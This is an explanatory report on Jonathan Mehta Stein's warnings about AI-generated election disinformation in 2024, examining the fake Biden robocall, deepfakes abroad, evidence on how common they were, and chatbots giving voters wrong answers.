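# Jonathan Mehta Stein's warnings about AI disinformation in the 2024 US election

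## Who is Jonathan Mehta Stein, and what did Stein warn would happen in 2024?

Jonathan Mehta Stein is an American civil rights attorney who spent five years as executive director of California Common Cause, the state affiliate of the good-government group Common Cause. From late 2023, Stein warned in op-eds, interviews and briefings that AI-generated fakes would flood American politics for the first time in the 2024 election, and that voters would no longer know which recordings and pictures to trust.

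Stein's background is in voting rights. According to Election SOS's *Jonathan Mehta Stein*, Stein took over at California Common Cause on 1 May 2020 after ten years on its board. Stein had earlier headed the voting rights program at the Asian Law Caucus, worked as a staff attorney for the ACLU of California and chaired Oakland's Public Ethics Commission. Ballotpedia's *California Common Cause* lists a successor, Darius Kemp, by July 2025. Stein grew up in Silicon Valley, attending an elementary school that backed onto Apple's parking lot, but never worked in the tech industry.

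On Election Day 2023, a year before the presidential vote, California Common Cause launched CITED, the California Institute (later Initiative) for Technology and Democracy. The launch announcement, California Common Cause's *Groundbreaking New Institute Launched to Combat Dangers of AI & Disinformation* (2023), lists its tasks as proposing state laws, analyzing others' proposals, lending expertise to officials and the press, and educating voters. Stein said on a podcast of the UC National Center for Free Speech and Civic Engagement (2024) that CITED was needed because Congress was not going to act and California legislators usually sought advice on technology bills from the industry's lobbyists. He said the lobbyists tended to answer that a bill would break the product or stifle innovation.

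### Deepfakes, briefly

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. A deepfake is realistic audio, video or an image, made or altered by AI, that shows something that did not happen. In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), Czech data analyst Josef Šlerka, interviewed about a fake conversation, said a deepfake can be made by recording something and having the software dub it, or by training the software first and having it generate the audio. A cruder deepfake video can be made from a photograph and a synthetic voice, as happened to two candidates in Bangladesh in January 2024.

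Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive people, while misinformation is false information whether or not anyone meant to deceive. A deepfake can start as disinformation and then spread as misinformation when people who believe it pass it on.

### Eight months of warnings

In a November 2023 CalMatters op-ed, *Californians want lawmakers to safeguard elections from artificial intelligence*, Stein called 2024 "the nation's first full-fledged AI election" and predicted that voters would routinely see deepfakes. Stein gave two hypothetical examples. In one, a robocall in Joe Biden's voice falsely tells hundreds of thousands of voters on the eve of the election that polling places have changed. In the other, a conspiracy theorist fakes a video of an election official "caught on tape" admitting that voting machines can be hacked, then posts it on a site built to look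 like a local newspaper.

Stein repeated both scenarios in January 2024 on *How AI Could Threaten Our Elections*, a program from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, this time imagining that the robocall went to millions. Common Cause dates the original broadcast to 10 January. Later that month, a fake Biden call did reach New Hampshire voters. CITED also published its white paper, *Democracy On Edge in the Digital Age*, in January. Gershenzon and Liebert (2024) wrote the body, and Stein signed the prologue, which added a counterfeit county elections website to the scenarios and described AI and disinformation as "an existential threat to the 2024 election."

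On a University of California podcast in June, Stein made the imaginary caller California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Stein also raised a new worry, about the weeks after the vote. Donald Trump's claims of a stolen election had failed in court in 2020, Stein said, but this time supporters could fake evidence of, for example, an official altering votes on a machine or an activist taking ballots out of a drop box. At a briefing that Ethnic Media Services held for community news outlets on 12 July, Stein said that "these threats are not theoretical," according to American Community Media's *How is AI Threatening Ethnic Voters?*, and named five countries where AI fakes had already affected elections.

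### The poll behind the op-ed

The CalMatters piece relied on a new poll from the Institute of Governmental Studies (IGS) at UC Berkeley. In *Broad-based, bipartisan support for state government action to counter threats*, DiCamillo (2023) reported that 84% of California voters were concerned about the dangers to the next year's elections, with 60% of all voters "very" concerned, and that 73% thought state government had a responsibility to act. The poll surveyed 6,342 registered voters online in English and Spanish between 24 and 30 October 2023, with a sampling error of about two percentage points. The Evelyn and Walter Haas Jr. Fund paid for it.

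However, the question asked how concerned people were "about the dangers that disinformation, deepfakes, and artificial intelligence pose." This wording treats the dangers as given and combines three topics, so the 84% includes any voters who worried only about lies on Facebook that didn't involve AI. Most people also knew little about AI. AP-NORC's *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023), a national survey from the same season, found that 54% of adults had not read or heard much about it.

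Stein also stretched the numbers a little. According to the op-ed, 78% of voters hold social media companies responsible for disinformation and think them incapable of fixing it. In the poll, 78% agreed only that the companies were making political discourse worse, and 60% said the companies could not deal with the problem without government. On KQED, Stein spoke of a unanimity "you don't see" on any other issue. That is a fair description of voters' concern, which was near 80% or above in every party. But on state action, 86% of Democrats said yes, compared with only 54% of Republicans, and 35% of Republicans said no. Stein also had a connection to the poll, as DiCamillo's release quotes Stein several times.

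### How the argument runs

Stein's argument starts with the falling cost of convincing fakes. They once took money and skill, but now, Stein told KQED, "the barriers to entry are really low and the costs are near zero." Foreign states could always afford to deceive, and now online trolls can too. An exercise in Arizona gives this argument decent support. In December 2023, officials there rehearsed AI attacks on an election, including fake emails seeking county passwords and a fake recording of a state official ordering polling places to stay open. The California Senate and Assembly elections committees' *Artificial Intelligence and Elections* (2024) notes that every AI tool in the exercise was free or cheap online and needed no special technical skill.

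The obvious target for a fake is a candidate. Stein's example was Biden falling down the stairs of Air Force One, which Stein thought almost playful. Stein worried more about fakes that targeted voting itself. A false message about polling places can keep someone from voting without changing anyone's opinion, and a false confession by an election official gives people who already suspect fraud the evidence they lacked.

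Finally, Stein feared that voters who cannot tell real from fake will believe whatever confirms their biases and reject the rest as fabricated, a retreat into "tribalism." In June, Stein added that people might instead find politics grosser than ever and stop voting or paying attention. Gershenzon and Liebert raised a related worry in the white paper, the "liar's dividend," in which a politician caught on a genuine recording can now dismiss it as AI.

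This is the weakest part of the warning, and Stein offered no study to support it. Gershenzon and Liebert themselves cited research suggesting that Americans are so used to political claims and counterclaims that hardly anything persuades them, true or false, though they replied that the barrage could still make voters more cynical. The predicted effect is also hard to separate from ordinary partisanship, since many people already believed what suited them before deepfakes existed.

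Another speaker at the July briefing, Brandon Silverman, cautioned that the existence of AI accounts "does not mean that they had a measurable or meaningful impact." Silverman co-founded CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on Facebook and Instagram. Silverman pointed out that people who run disinformation campaigns want the public to think nothing can be trusted, so a warning that makes the campaigns sound all-powerful helps them. The statement "Voters are not going to know what images, audio and video they can trust" is uncomfortably close to that kind of warning.

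Stein did not want to ban AI, and granted on KQED that it could help election offices run more efficiently, help campaigns with little money reach voters, and improve get-out-the-vote drives. But when the host asked whether AI was just the next stage after Barack Obama's text messages and Trump's social media, Stein said no and called the new power to deceive "a quantum leap."

### Who was most at risk, and what voters should do

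Parenteau-Decker (2024) reported in *Political News Is in Its ‘Double-Checking Era’* that Stein, at the July briefing, called disinformation a "particular threat to voters of color," and to immigrants and low-income people. Stein's reason was that people have tried for centuries to trick these voters out of voting, and AI gives them new ways to do it. Human Rights Watch's *Disinformation About US Elections Targets Communities of Color* (2024) made a similar complaint about targeting a month later.

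The most concrete evidence at the briefing came from Jinxia Niu of the nonprofit Chinese for Affirmative Action, whose team had documented more than 600 pieces of disinformation on Chinese-language social media in twelve months. Much of it was translated from English, but the corrections were not translated because community outlets lacked the staff. A good deal then circulated in private chats on apps like WeChat, where fact-checkers couldn't see it. So the problem Niu described comes mostly from language barriers and a lack of money, and AI speeds it up. Voters affected by this problem were also more likely than others to want state action. *Tabulations from a late October 2023 Poll of California Registered Voters* (DiCamillo, 2023) reports that 82% of those born abroad wanted it, compared with 71% of those born in the United States.

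Stein expected any law passed in 2024 to take effect only in 2025, so voters would have to protect themselves. Stein advised them to get news directly from established outlets such as the Associated Press, the *New York Times* or a trusted local paper, and to look up any suspiciously perfect image or clip on social media before sharing it. Other newsrooms would have the story if it was real, and would otherwise be silent or debunking it. Stein mentioned some signs of a fake, such as lips out of sync with the words and skin without pores, but admitted that they are easy to miss on a small screen and that the fakes were improving. Pilar Marrero, the moderator, added that Google now put AI-generated material at the top of its results, so people had to scroll past it to check anything.

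### Slovakia

Stein's main example was Slovakia. On 28 September 2023, two days before the vote, a video spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová. The video was a still picture with subtitles and a poor soundtrack. Savoia adds in *Slovakia’s election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger* that the supposed plan included buying votes from the Roma minority, and describes a separate fake, posted by the far-right Republika party, in which Šimečka promised to raise the price of beer. Stein conflated the two fakes on KQED.

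Kőváry Sólymos reconstructed the day. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded the video on Telegram at 12:05 from a private account whose owner nobody has identified. Around three o'clock, Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook. Police warned about AI fakes within an hour or so, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked the video shortly before ten that night. One of them estimated the total at just over 100,000 views. Savoia wrote that "millions" heard the Slovak recordings, which is hard to reconcile with that count, even allowing for the beer clip.

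Whether the deepfake changed the result is disputed. Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Stein told the June podcast that Fico "came from behind and won in the final days." The subtitle of The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) goes further and credits a digitally altered video with swinging the vote. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, think this is too simple. Part of the story rests on exit polls that had Šimečka ahead, and they suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. (Exit polls question people who have already voted, so an error in them can't be evidence that voters changed their minds beforehand.) They also point to years of pro-Kremlin propaganda, old sympathies with Russia, and a government that only 18% of Slovaks trusted. More than half the population already believed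 stories about manipulated elections.

The fake may still have done harm. It came out during Slovakia's pre-election "silence period," when the media may not discuss election developments, and well-known politicians shared it. Nobody has measured its effect, but *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that it galvanized disenchanted voters, while conceding that the analysis is speculative.

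Stein also got the type of election wrong. On KQED and in the white paper's prologue, Stein called the Slovak and Bangladeshi votes presidential, and in June described Šimečka as a candidate for "head of state." Both elections were parliamentary, and Slovakia's president at the time, Zuzana Čaputová, was not on the ballot. The error matters because Stein's phrase "one of the two presidential candidates" makes the Slovak race sound like an American one, in which a smear against one person might decide the result, when Slovaks were choosing among many parties.

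### Bangladesh and the other countries

Bangladesh is an even weaker example, because deepfakes weren't needed to decide its election. Stein's prologue cited a December 2023 *Financial Times* article, excerpted by Election Law Blog, about pro-government outlets and influencers promoting cheap AI fakes. In one clip, a synthetic news anchor berated the United States. Another showed an opposition leader wavering over support for Gazans, a ruinous position in a Muslim-majority country. But International IDEA's *Bangladesh General Election, 7 January 2024* records that the main opposition party boycotted the vote, after the courts had convicted up to 1,500 of its members, and that the ruling Awami League won 223 of 300 seats.

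Local fact-checkers looked for AI and found little. In *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, Aman judged its use "not widespread" compared with recycled videos, forged news graphics and fake Facebook profiles. Two deepfakes did get attention. They appeared to show Beauty Begum and Abdullah Nahid Nigar, independent women candidates in different constituencies, each withdrawing and endorsing a rival. The Nigar video circulated on polling day, and Raso found in *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* that its makers had animated a picture from her Facebook profile. Nigar's pages put out warnings. Some commenters clearly believed the videos, but Nigar won and Begum lost, so we can infer almost nothing from these two cases about how many votes such videos can change.

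Stein's choice of Bangladesh as a guide to where things were heading looks better now than it did in 2024, because AI-generated media did flood the country's 2026 election campaign. Islam and Abrar's *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules* documents invented voters praising parties. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) describes a synthetic Mahathir Mohamad, the former Malaysian prime minister, endorsing the exiled Sheikh Hasina.

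Stein said less about Pakistan, India and Argentina. *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media* describes fakes in Pakistan of the imprisoned Imran Khan and others in Khan's party calling for a boycott, which would have kept their own supporters at home. Stein described an "arms race" in India, where some candidates used deepfakes of themselves and their opponents, and the rest felt they had to keep up. Stein only mentioned Argentina, and gave no measure of votes changed in any of the three countries. Stein nonetheless treated the foreign elections as "a dry run," and said in June 2024 that all of it was "coming to the US in the next five or six months."

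## Did fake calls and images do the damage Stein feared?

The first American test came eleven days after Stein spoke on KQED. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received calls or voicemails from a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's. The voice complained that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats into the Republican primary ("What a bunch of malarkey") and asked listeners to "save your vote for the November election." It added, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," although people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

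### How a consultant and a magician made the call

The fullest account comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Steve Kramer for the calls. Kramer was a political consultant who claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. On the Friday, he asked a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, for a Sunday night robocall to about 25,000 numbers. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed a script to an acquaintance, whom New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) identified as Paul Carpenter, a street magician from Louisiana. Carpenter cloned Biden's voice with ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid $150 for them through Venmo. In *‘Not the AI election’*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2024) reported that Carpenter said the audio took 20 minutes and cost one dollar to make.

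Kramer chose the caller ID more carefully. He wanted a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call, and he searched federal campaign filings for one. He picked the number of a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign to write Biden's name in on the ballot. The recording told people to call that number to get off the list, and the first puzzled voter reached her at about 6:17 that evening. By eight she had received ten more calls, but it was too late to stop the robocalls because Voice Broadcasting had placed the last of the 9,581 at 7:12.

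She reported the calls to the state attorney general the next morning, and investigators traced them to their source. An industry group that tracks robocalls found that Lingo Telecom had put many of the calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life named Voice Broadcasting, a sister company, whose client was Kramer. On 6 February officials ordered Lingo and Life to stop. The public learned of Kramer's part on 23 February, when Carpenter told NBC News, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later.

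Kramer said he had wanted to warn the country about AI. He testified that the call was to be "my one good deed this year" (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). In a radio interview, he compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws.

Kramer's behavior fits this explanation badly. The morning after the calls, he texted Carpenter a news story about them and wrote "shhhhhhh," and he later said nobody could trace a spoofed call. According to Carpenter, Kramer also asked him to delete their emails. Someone staging a warning might keep quiet for a few days to let it work, but Kramer kept quiet for five weeks, until Carpenter exposed him. At the time of the calls, Kramer was also working for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden. Phillips stood to gain if Biden's write-in supporters stayed home,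 but he and Kramer both said he did not know about the scheme.

### A fine, a trial and a lawsuit

The FCC set the fine at $6 million in September 2024. Its staff verified 3,000 of the calls, and the commission charged $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the conduct was egregious. The offense was the false caller ID, so Kramer could have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo settled for $1 million. On 8 February 2024, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI voices.

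In 2024, New Hampshire's attorney general charged Steven Kramer over AI-generated robocalls imitating President Biden (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). He faced 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 voters. In June 2025, a jury acquitted him of all the charges before it, 11 of each kind.

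Ramer described how the defense relied heavily on the primary's unusual status. The Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the calendar at Biden's request, and Biden had stayed off the ballot. Kramer's lawyers argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll outside the voter suppression law, that Biden was not a declared candidate, and that the recording never named him. So the acquittal doesn't show that the jurors thought the call was harmless. The first two arguments would not have helped someone who faked Biden's voice before a general election in which he was running.

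The League of Women Voters and three voters who had received the call also sued. Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted a consent judgment, a settlement that the court approves and can enforce, according to the League's *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025). Kramer never appeared, so the judge took the allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) recommended $7,500 for each voter. This was triple the combined $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under state election law, because Kramer had acted willfully.

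The final judgment also bars Kramer from "orchestrating a deceptive and coercive robocall campaign," according to Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer planned to defy the judgment and had refused to pay the FCC's fine.

### How close did Stein's scenario come?

Stein's forecast was a good one. Kramer's call matched the scenario in Stein's CalMatters op-ed of two months earlier in voice, timing and the aim of interfering with voting, and it was as cheap as Stein had said such fakes would be. On KQED, Stein had also listed "campaigns themselves" among the likely culprits, which is close to describing Kramer, a consultant with a candidate for a client.

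Kramer's call had fewer than 10,000 recipients, though, while Stein had imagined at least hundreds of thousands. Instead of sending voters to the wrong polling place, it had to persuade them not to vote, and its argument was poor.

New Hampshire's secretary of state, Scanlan (2024), told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State* that it was hard to know whether the call kept anyone at home, but that turnout had set a record for a Democratic primary with an incumbent seeking a second term. The record doesn't rule out an effect, because the write-in campaign could have raised turnout across the state while the call lowered it among the people who received it. Scanlan didn't compare those people with similar voters whom Voice Broadcasting didn't call, which would be a better test and is possible because officials record who voted, though not how.

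All three voters in the lawsuit realized the call was fake, and they all voted. But people who sue over a fake are probably better than average at spotting one. When the former party chair rang back one of the numbers on her phone that Sunday, the woman who answered said she'd had a call from President Biden.

Still, even if one in ten of the calls had kept a voter at home, fewer than a thousand votes would have been lost in a primary that Biden won anyway. Scanlan also said that the secretary of state, the attorney general and the governor quickly issued a joint warning, and that the state and national press were already covering the story. The officials had a full day to respond, but would have had only hours if the calls had gone out on the morning of the vote.

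### Fake pictures of Trump

On KQED, Stein's American example was a fake photo of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became the public face of the federal response to Covid. It appeared in an ad from the campaign of Ron DeSantis, who was running against Trump for the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. A well-funded campaign like DeSantis's could have paid for a doctored photo long before generative AI. Stein was also less worried about fakes that attacked candidates, as this one did, than about lies about voting.

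A second group of pictures showed Trump with Black supporters. Jinxia Niu, not Stein, mentioned them at the July 2024 briefing. According to American Community Media, Niu said right-wing Chinese influencers were sharing these AI-generated photos, along with others that portrayed Biden's supporters as "crazy." Since much of this material spreads in private chats, a count of fakes in public posts will miss some of what reaches immigrant voters.

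### How common were AI fakes in 2024?

Stein told the same briefing that Indian voters were "bombarded with millions of deep fakes." In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied a much smaller set, all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They sorted the cases by whether anyone had meant to deceive, and estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI.

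Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. In California, for example, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters. Each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars by hiring an editor or an actor. Kapoor and Narayanan put the New Hampshire call in this group because a voice impersonator could have recorded it about as easily. They also doubted that many people would believe the president was phoning them personally. That point is weak, because campaigns often send recorded messages from politicians, and a listener only had to believe that Biden had recorded one.

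The two figures, millions and 78, measure different things. Each entry in the database is an incident that journalists noticed, which may involve one picture or thousands of copies. The database omits private messages and fakes that nobody recognized. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have many gaps, though they note that a similar database from the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had only 133 entries. It also includes some items that were not AI, such as a video with a hired stage actor that *WIRED* had marked as AI.

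Kapoor and Narayanan cite the News Literacy Project, an educational nonprofit, which found that "cheap fakes," made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the US election. This ratio is better evidence than a raw count of AI fakes because some gaps in the record, such as private chats, affect both kinds and so distort the ratio less. It could still be too high if fact-checkers failed to recognize convincing AI fakes.

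Meta's figure also suggests that AI played a small role in election misinformation. Tuquero quoted Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, as saying that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the major elections of 2024. However, the figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to rate and doesn't show how many people saw the fakes. Meta also has an obvious interest in a low number.

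Experts Tuquero interviewed after the vote mostly thought AI had mattered little. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University said there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" to mislead voters about polling places, the scenario Stein had pictured. Schiff's team had built a database of political deepfakes and found that their most common purpose was satire. Foreign governments tried to interfere, but often used actors rather than AI. One video, which analysts linked to a Russian network, showed a woman falsely claiming that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run. The rumor that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets spread through speeches by Trump and JD Vance, and AI pictures of it came afterward.

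### Were there few fakes because people prevented them?

Schiff thought that platform rules, new state laws and public warnings had helped. If so, Stein could claim some credit for the quiet election. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) reached a similar view after interviewing campaign professionals, but warned that the companies' restraint was now weakening while the tools improved. There is some direct evidence that precautions helped. According to Tuquero, Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates, although many of those requests may have been jokes.

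Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that the supply of lies was never what limited disinformation. People look for claims that suit what they already believe, and a partisan who wants to think badly of Harris will accept a clumsily edited video. More fakes compete for the same small audience. They add that this applies best to polarized countries with close races, where both sides already reach their voters. The United States fits that description well.

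The prevalence of cheap fakes, made with video editing or hired actors, favors their account. Safeguards on AI tools could explain the use of these methods only if deceivers turned to them after AI companies refused their requests, but editing was common long before there were such requests to refuse. The argument is about persuasion, though, and is much less reassuring about fakes that give false polling places, where the warnings and the quick official response may have mattered more.

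### Why the effect is hard to measure

Ballots are secret, so nobody can check whether seeing a fake changed someone's vote. Researchers can ask voters in surveys, but people don't reliably know what changed their minds, and those who saw the fake often already differed from those who didn't. They also saw months of advertising and news. With so many other influences, an effect of a few hundred votes would be impossible to detect, even though it could decide a local race.

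Effects on trust are even harder to measure, because trust can fall for many reasons, including warnings about disinformation. There is better evidence that politicians tried to exploit doubt about what is real. Tuquero reported that Trump dismissed a real montage of his gaffes and a real crowd of Harris supporters as AI, and that Mark Robinson, North Carolina's lieutenant governor, blamed AI for offensive posts on a pornography forum. These cases match the "liar's dividend" described in CITED's white paper, but they don't show how many voters believed the politicians' claims.

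Kapoor and Narayanan's (2024) testimony on other uses of deepfakes, *Reducing harm from deepfakes*, gave an example of how anecdotes mislead. Headlines in 2023 described criminals cloning relatives' voices to ask for money. Yet reported losses to scams in which someone poses as a friend or relative fell from $76 million in 2022 to $68 million in 2023. Nobody knew how many of these scams had used AI, so the alarm may have been about a type of crime that existed before it.

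Brandon Silverman was therefore right to caution, at the July briefing, against assuming that AI accounts have influence. His caution applied to a case in that week's news, the US Justice Department's disruption of a Russian campaign with nearly 1,000 AI-generated profiles on X. The number of profiles indicates the effort behind the campaign but not how much it influenced people. Silverman also said that most misinformation is misleading without being strictly false, and compared saying that the moon is made of cheese with saying that some people say it is. Counts of deepfakes leave out such misleading claims. He advised answering recurring false stories, whoever spreads them, rather than responding to each item.

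By July 2025, research further supported the skeptics. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the large effects predicted for 2024 did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI.

### Stein after the forecast

Stein's claims had already shifted before the vote. In August 2024, in Common Cause's *Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Score Major Legislative Win*, Stein still said that AI disinformation could undermine election processes and was visible "in this presidential election." But the next month, Stein and the state assembly member Marc Berman argued in an op-ed that a single deepfake just before the election might swing a few thousand votes and change the outcome (Berman and Mehta Stein, 2024). This claim is easier to defend than a prediction of a flood of fakes, since it needs only one fake and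 a close race. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because an election without a damaging deepfake leaves one just as possible in the next.

Stein did not revisit the forecast on a July 2025 panel recorded for Capitol Weekly's *Special Episode* (2025). Stein, by then executive director of CITED, listed deepfakes among the harms of social media, along with screen addiction and damage to teenage girls' mental health. When the moderator asked about misinformation and elections, Mona Pasquil Rogers of Meta cited Clegg's post on the 2024 elections. Stein didn't dispute it and talked about chatbots giving voters wrong information. Another panelist, Camille Crittenden of the University of California, said that eye-catching fakes draw attention away from the algorithms that influence policing, housing and health care.

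Before the November 2026 midterms, Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to allow political robocalls to cellphones without prior consent, including calls with AI-generated voices. Writing for the National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) objected in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* that this could spread deepfakes of recognizable voices. Granting the petition would not have legalized the false caller ID for which the FCC fined Kramer, because the petition concerned consent. Six days before the vote, Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the FCC had "zero plans" to act on the request.

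## How did chatbots mislead voters, and was it put right?

A chatbot can give a voter false election information in reply to an honest question without anyone planning it, whereas somebody had to script, record and pay for the fake Biden call. Most chatbot errors are therefore misinformation rather than disinformation. Because the company's own product generates the falsehood, it is unclear whether Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for users' posts, applies.

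A chatbot's error is less dangerous than a deepfake in that it normally reaches only one person at a time. But that person has just asked how to vote and will probably act on the answer.

### Why a chatbot can be confidently wrong

A chatbot runs on a large language model, software that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow others. When someone asks how to register to vote in Nevada, the model produces the kind of sentence that usually answers such a question. Many states close registration weeks before an election, so an early deadline sounds right, but Nevada has allowed people to register on Election Day since 2019. Four of five models tested in January 2024 got this wrong. Their false answers read as smoothly as true ones because the models learned to write from well-written text, whether or not it was accurate.

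Rules also change after a model's training ends. Most chatbots can now search the web before answering, which helps, but a search can turn up an old page. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) give an example from Arizona in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the nonprofit Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). Voters there used to have five business days after an election to fix a ballot signature that officials couldn't verify, but for 2026 they have five calendar days. Five of the six models tested gave the old deadline at least once. Election Day was Tuesday 3 November, so the deadline was Sunday the 8th, but a voter who relied on the old rule would have thought it was Tuesday the 10th and could have missed it.

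The ISD researchers call this pattern "false certainty." When a rule had recently changed or depended on the voter's circumstances, the models often gave a definite answer without mentioning that it might not apply.

### Grok and the nine states

Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024 and endorsed Kamala Harris. Within hours, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, told users that Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states. Axios' *Musk's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, secretaries of state say* (2024) lists them as Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington.

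In Minnesota, for example, state law gave the major parties until 71 days before the general election to certify their presidential nominees, which in 2024 meant 26 August. Biden withdrew 36 days before that date. Democratic delegates nominated Harris in an online vote that ended on 5 August, three weeks before the deadline. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explained that the party did not have to take Biden off the ballot first because it had not yet formally nominated him.

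Only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, but they posted screenshots of its answer that got millions of views, according to the Taipei Times. X warned subscribers that Grok "may confidently provide factually incorrect information," as Gurley (2024) noted, but people who saw only a screenshot may not have seen the warning. The screenshots accurately showed what Grok had written, so anyone checking them for the signs of a deepfake that Stein had described, such as lips out of sync, would have found none.

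Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, learned of the claim when people began asking his office to check it. He, other secretaries of state and their national association contacted X. Simon described the company's first response as a "shoulder shrug." Grok kept repeating the false answer for ten days, until 31 July.

On 5 August, the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington sent Musk an open letter asking X to have Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, their association's voting information site, as ChatGPT already did. Fernando (2024) reported in *5 U.S. states push Elon Musk to fix Grok* that the secretaries also warned that such errors are to be expected from chatbots built on large language models. Later that month, X added a line directing users to Vote.gov, another official site, above Grok's answers about elections.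 Simon, who had been "deeply disappointed" at first, commended the company.

The letter got the secretaries most of what they asked for, but it can't have caused the correction, which came five days earlier. The officials' private complaints may have prompted the correction, though X has not explained what changed.

### What the fix left undone

Grok still answered election questions below the new line, so a wrong answer could appear under the link to the right one. The line also did nothing about screenshots already in circulation. Fernando (2024) observed in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot* that it did not address Grok's image generator either. Users were posting many fake pictures of Harris and Trump on X, and researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had got Grok to produce images of Harris taking drugs.

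Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that warns about AI's dangers, told the *Guardian* that Grok used popular posts on X to write its answers. This could create a loop in which Grok repeats a rumor in an answer and a screenshot of the answer makes the rumor more popular. Nobody has shown that the ballot error started this way.

The damage was probably small. Simon considered the error relatively low-stakes because it would not have stopped anyone from voting. The secretaries estimated that the posts reached millions of people, but that gives little indication of how many believed them. Simon worried that the next wrong answer might be about where to vote or whether someone could vote.

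### Did Stein warn about this?

Like the robocalls in Stein's scenario, Grok's error spread false information about an election to a mass audience within days. But in Stein's scenarios, somebody sets out to deceive. Four weeks after the secretaries' letter, Stein and Marc Berman published their op-ed, *A California bill would ban deepfakes that could swing the election*. They blamed "candidates, conspiracy theorists, foreign states and online trolls" and mentioned neither Grok nor chatbots. The omission is surprising because the Grok case was recent, involved a large platform and supported their view that such companies should do more to protect elections.

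At the Capitol Weekly panel in July 2025, Stein brought up chatbots that give voters wrong information. By then there was better evidence for this problem than for a flood of deepfakes, because researchers had been testing chatbots on voting questions for a year and a half.

### The first big test, in January 2024

The best-known early test took place at Columbia University on 25 January 2024, two days after New Hampshire's primary. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a research lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, brought together more than 40 election officials and AI experts. They tested five models (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral) on 26 questions that a voter might ask. Teams of these experts then rated all 130 answers.

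Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that most raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, for instance because they could discourage someone from voting. Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message through "Vote by Text," a service that does not exist. Gemini denied that there was any voting precinct in a majority-Black Philadelphia zip code. GPT-4 did best, partly because it referred people to official sites instead of listing polling places. The only question that all five models answered accurately was about evidence on whether the 2020 election was stolen, which suggests that the companies had prepared for that topic.

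The companies objected that the testers had reached the models through their APIs, the connections developers use to build a model into their own software. These can lack the safeguards of the public chatbots. Meta's spokesman told Burke (2024), in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’*, that the findings were "meaningless" for this reason. Meta said that when it put the same questions to its public chatbot, the chatbot mostly referred people to election authorities.

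The objection is a good reason not to treat 51% as the error rate ordinary users encountered, but "meaningless" is too strong. Voters could have encountered Llama 2's errors through other companies' public chatbots that used it, such as Perplexity Labs and Poe.

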